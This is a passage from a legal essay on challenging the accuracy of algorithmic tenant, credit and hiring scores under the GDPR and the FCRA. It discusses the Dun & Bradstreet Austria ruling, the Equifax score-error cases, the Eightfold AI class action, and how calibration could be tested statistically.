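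That is the closest the Court has come to a rule about methods. It did not explain what makes a procedure appropriate or hold that a badly made score is inaccurate personal data. Ana would also lose these rights if her landlord treated the score as only one of several considerations.

In the second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the scoring company had actually applied to her data. A formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The scoring company could instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If it believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the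 information to the regulator or the court, which would weigh her interests against the company's.

For Ana, this could produce a sentence such as "without the eviction suit your score would be 25%". She would learn which entry is worth disputing, and that her neighbourhood had added ten points. The explanation would not show whether people with a score of 50% default half the time, because even a very poorly calibrated model can have a clear explanation.

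Ana would probably have to go through a regulator to get the test results. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the accuracy principle, so a regulator who thinks the principle covers methods can ask the company for the default rate at each score. An American plaintiff has to prove the inaccuracy herself.

### A clearer statement, or a note

Ana may accept the calculation but still object to the report, for example because it says "high risk" and leaves out the 50%. The useful remedy is new wording that gives the probability, the event and the period. In the United States she would have to argue that the old wording was materially misleading. In Europe she could also use the second half of Article 16, which lets people have incomplete data completed, "including by means of providing a supplementary statement".

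The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, does not treat a score as inaccurate if it is recorded as a prediction, so it would not require the company to rectify it. An organisation that rejects a rectification request should still, as good practice, add a note that the person disputes the data and why.

The FCRA has a similar fallback. If a reinvestigation doesn't settle the dispute, the consumer can file a short statement. The agency may limit the statement to 100 words if it helps the consumer write it. Later reports must include the statement or a fair summary of it.

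Such a note can help only if someone reads it. A landlord who opens the report may be swayed by "I withheld one month's rent because the boiler was broken, and the landlord withdrew the suit after repairing it." But if his software rejects everyone above 25%, nobody will see the note. A note saying only that she disagrees with the 50% would be nearly useless even to a careful reader, because it gives no reason to prefer another figure.

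### What Ana's rent payments would prove

Suppose Ana finds another flat and pays her rent on time for a year. She could send the company her bank statements, but they would be weak evidence against the 50%. Imagine that the default rate for people with her score must be either 50% or 30%, and that both seem equally likely at the start. Half of the people in the first case pay, and 70% in the second. Her payments therefore raise the probability that 30% is the right figure from 50% to only

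$$\frac{0.7}{0.7 + 0.5} \approx 58\%$$

Now take all 200 people who received 50%, and suppose that a court will reject the figure if so few defaults would happen less than one time in twenty when 50% is right. If the defaults are independent, the chance of $k$ or fewer is

$$P(X \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{200}{j} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{200}$$

This comes to about 4% for 87 defaults and just over 5% for 88, so 87 is the highest number of defaults that would count against the figure as too high. A landlord who thought 50% was too low would need at least 113 defaults. The smallest group that could fail this test has five people, all of whom would have to pay.

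Whether the test catches a wrong figure depends on how wrong it is:

| Actual default rate | Chance that 200 outcomes expose the error | People needed for an 80% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 45% | 36% | about 620 |
| 40% | 86% | about 150 |
| 30% | almost 100% | about 40 |

A small company can therefore find out fairly quickly that its 50% should be 30%, but may never learn that it should be 45%. A very large company can detect errors too small to matter. If 9,800 of 20,000 people with a 50% prediction default, chance is a poor explanation for the gap, but a sensible landlord wouldn't care whether the figure is 49% or 50%. A court has to ask both whether the error is real and whether it is large enough to matter.

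The formula is also harder to apply because landlords refuse many people with Ana's score. Suppose they refuse 120 of the 200 and accept 80 who have good references, and 30 of those 80 default. That rate of 37.5% would fail the test if the landlords had picked the 80 at random, but they picked applicants they trusted, so 50% could still be right for the whole 200. Defaults can also cluster, which makes the total vary more than the formula allows. For example, a local factory might close and 30 of the 200 might lose their jobs together.

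Ana can't do this counting because she has only her own outcome, and the company has the rest. In an American court, she would have to allege specific facts before she could force the company to hand over its data.

### A score that fell when it should have risen

Kendrick Robinson, who had no lawyer, faced that requirement in Tennessee. According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Order Adopting Report and Recommendation to Grant Motion to Dismiss*, he said that Equifax had settled an earlier suit by agreeing to pay him $2,500 and remove four bankruptcies, a car loan account and four lenders' enquiries from his file. After the removals, his score fell 25 points from 614, and he sued again.

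Robinson tried to estimate what his score should have been. Removing one enquiry had once raised it by 3 points, so he allowed 12 points for removing four. Removing a different car account had raised it by 6 points. He estimated that the bankruptcies had lowered it by 30 to 100 points. These adjustments give a score between 662 and 732, though he claimed it should have been in the upper 700s.

The court dismissed Robinson's claim in March 2026 because he had merely asserted that the lower score was inaccurate. He had not alleged any harm, such as a refused loan or a higher interest rate, or explained what Equifax did unreasonably. The order is a weak precedent because his complaint was a single confused paragraph, nobody objected to the magistrate judge's recommendation, and the dismissal leaves him free to sue again.

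Still, a fall of 25 points after the removal of four bankruptcies needs an explanation. Scoring models often sort people into groups and use a different formula for each, so someone who leaves the group with bankruptcies may compare badly with the people in his new group. The gain from removing several items also needn't equal the sum of the gains from removing each one alone. Or the fall may have come from a software error. Robinson couldn't tell, because the Act did not entitle him to see the calculation. In Europe, if a lender had relied heavily on his score, he could have asked how each removal affected it.

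It would have helped him a great deal to show, for example, that the formula was still counting a deleted bankruptcy, or that the same model had produced two different scores from the same file on the same day.

Other plaintiffs have been able to point to a calculation error. *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax's Motion To Dismiss* (Maatman, Riley and McCormack, 2023) reports that in spring 2022 a coding error caused Equifax to miscalculate about 12% of scores over three weeks, with errors of 20 points or more. People who had failed to get loans, paid higher interest or needed a co-signer brought a class action. Equifax argued that the accuracy duty in section 1681e(b) does not apply to credit scores, and that the error was not wilful.

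In September 2023 Judge Leigh Martin May of the federal court in northern Georgia let the claim of a wilful violation by Equifax go ahead. She noted that the cases Equifax cited involved a different complaint, that correctly reported scores had misled people. Equifax had been replacing the old scoring system, and she took this as a sign that the company knew the system was outdated. Equifax later agreed to pay $100 million, according to Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit*.

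The Equifax ruling is good authority that an agency can breach the accuracy duty by reporting a number its formula didn't produce. Maatman and colleagues go further and conclude that an agency can no longer argue that the duty leaves out credit scores, which is too strong for one trial judge's ruling made before anyone had presented evidence. Equifax's error was easy to verify because the company could find the right score by running the correct software on the same file. If the formula itself predicts a 50% chance of default for people who default 30% of the time, Ana's complaint looks more like the cases that Judge May set aside. The Third Circuit's footnote in *Bibbs*, which let lenders rely on scores calculated from accurate reports, also weakens her case.

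### The case against Eightfold

The pending class action over Eightfold AI's hiring scores may decide how far the FCRA applies to scoring. Erin Kistler has a computer science degree and about 19 years' experience managing products and projects. In December 2025 she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal through Eightfold's web pages. PayPal did not interview her. The following month she and another applicant, Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold in a California state court.

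Kistler and Bhaumik, in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, use Eightfold's publications to describe how it calculates its "Match Score". A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job description. The software then works out features such as overlap in skills, fit in seniority, resemblance to people who did well in the job, and "hireability", the likelihood that the applicant would join a company like this one. Finally, it combines the features into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, using tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs with known outcomes. The plaintiffs allege that employers often reject low-scoring applicants before anyone reads their applications.

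The plaintiffs claim that the score is a consumer report. The Act's definition covers information that bears on a person's "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living" and that an employer uses in hiring. The plaintiffs say that Eightfold assembles and evaluates such information, as a consumer reporting agency does, because it adds material from sites such as LinkedIn and GitHub, draws inferences about applicants' attitudes and intelligence, and keeps their data to evaluate other people.

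*When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, holds that this argument gets stronger as a tool moves from organising facts towards producing inferences and scores. A score may come under the law in California because it is a judgment about a person, the same quality that exempted a score from the accuracy duty in Landshut.

Eightfold asked the court to dismiss the case. According to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), the company argues that it makes software employers build into their own systems, and that the FCRA does not regulate software that analyses information from applicants for an employer's internal use. The law firm article *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* describes another possible defence, based on the Act's exemption for a company's own transactions or experiences with a consumer.

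The most helpful precedent for Eightfold is *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California. Fannie Mae, which buys home loans from lenders, licensed them software that assessed borrowers. The software treated a couple's short sale, a sale for less than the debt with the lender's agreement, as a foreclosure, and the couple had trouble getting a new mortgage. The court held, two to one, that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency. It reasoned that the lenders had used the software to evaluate the couple, and that Fannie Mae had supplied it to help lenders identify loans it would buy.

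The plaintiffs' best answer is that Eightfold allegedly supplies its own data about the applicant as well as a tool, whereas Fannie Mae's lenders entered credit reports they had ordered themselves. The complaint cites 2024 guidance from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau that supported this distinction. But the bureau rescinded the guidance in May 2025, so the plaintiffs have to rely on the words of the Act.

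The case moved to the federal court for northern California and was still at the pleading stage on 29 April 2026, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). No ruling on Eightfold's motion appears to have been reported.

Winning on the definition would not show that anyone's score was wrong. Kistler says that nobody gave her a copy of her report, and her other complaints about her own applications concern missing notices and certifications. A win might at least let applicants see their scores. The exemption for risk scores limits what agencies must disclose, but the Act separately requires an employer to give an applicant a copy of a consumer report before rejecting her because of it, so she should receive any score the report contains.

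### Reasonable procedures for a match score

If Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency, it must follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy. No court has decided what that means for a score from 0 to 5, but case law on records gives some guidance.

The cheapest procedure is to say what the score predicts. Eightfold's marketing, as the complaint quotes it, describes training on outcomes such as who got interviews, offers or hires. A model that learned only from those would predict what employers do, which is different from how well somebody would work. A recruiter who takes a 4.5 to mean "likely to be good at this job" would then have a false impression that one line of text could prevent. (Eightfold may also train on performance. If so, the line should say that.)

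After *Cortez*, a company that attaches an online profile to an applicant only because the names match can hardly call its procedure reasonable. Eightfold could show each applicant her profile and let her correct it before the software scores her, because many vacancies are filled within the thirty days that the Act allows for a dispute.

Then the company has to compare its scores with outcomes, which is harder for hiring than for rentals. It can't tell from a vacancy with 300 applicants and one hire whether people with a 4 do better than people with a 3, so it would have to pool similar jobs. The score also influences the outcome. If recruiters open only the applications that score 4 or more, nobody with a 2 will get an interview, and the model will seem to separate strong candidates from weak ones perfectly.

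Recruiters could avoid this by reading a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. Suppose they read 400 from people who scored 4 or more and 400 from people who scored below 3. If they want to interview 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, the score is useful. If the numbers are 56 and 48, chance could easily explain the difference, and relying on the score is hardly better than drawing lots. The same test would show whether the model works for groups where the employer has reason to doubt it, such as people returning after years away from paid work.

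A company should also compare scores before and after it changes its software. This is cheap. If an error like Equifax's affects 12% of files, the chance that a random sample of 50 files contains none of them is

$$0.88^{50} \approx 0.2\%$$

so somebody running 50 old files through the new code would almost certainly have noticed.

These procedures wouldn't make every score right, and the Act does not require that. An agency that followed them and still gave Kistler a 2 when she would have been excellent would not be liable to her. How much testing is reasonable should also depend on the harm a score can cause, as in Judge Fong's balancing test for misleading entries. Software that sets the order in which applications are read needs less testing than software whose low scores keep applications from being read at all.

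### Who should bear the burden?

In *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*, the lawyer Polenberg (2026) argues that courts should leave these obligations to legislators. He would ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to someone else, and who controlled how the system ran. In his view, an AI tool only responds when an employer or applicant activates it, so its maker doesn't "furnish" a report. Otherwise, he argues, any company that builds an AI tool would be responsible for every output.

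His questions are sensible, but the point about activation would also exclude credit bureaus, which produce a report only when a lender asks for one, and nobody thinks they fall outside the Act. The answers to his other questions depend on facts that neither side has yet proved. Polenberg himself grants that marketing materials aren't sworn evidence of how the platform operates.

The practical case for placing the burden on the scorer is that nobody else can test the score. An employer who fills three posts a year will never have enough outcomes to do so, and an applicant has only one. The scorer sees outcomes from many customers and has to build the test only once. Customers can't be relied on to demand a test either. An employer with 300 applicants loses little when the software wrongly rejects a good one, because there are others, so the employer has much less reason than the rejected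 applicant to care about that kind of error.

The objection about cost is more serious than the one about definition. A new company has no outcome data yet, so requiring a full calibration table from the first day would protect established firms from competition. This is a reason to scale the duty to the data a company has or could reasonably collect. Only a scoring company's customers know whether the people they hired did well, so its contracts would need to require them to report back.

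Another objection is that the burden could push scoring out of the law's reach. The FCRA's accuracy duty doesn't cover an employer that scores applicants with its own data, just as it doesn't cover a landlord who does his own scoring. If vendors that pool data become liable and vendors that only license software do not, vendors will have a reason to stop pooling and let each employer train its own model. Those models would learn from fewer people and would probably predict worse, and applicants would have no FCRA right to dispute the scores. Courts can't close that gap by reading "consumer reporting agency" broadly, because the employer isn't supplying a report to anyone else. The GDPR avoids the problem because the employer would be a controller and would owe the duty itself.
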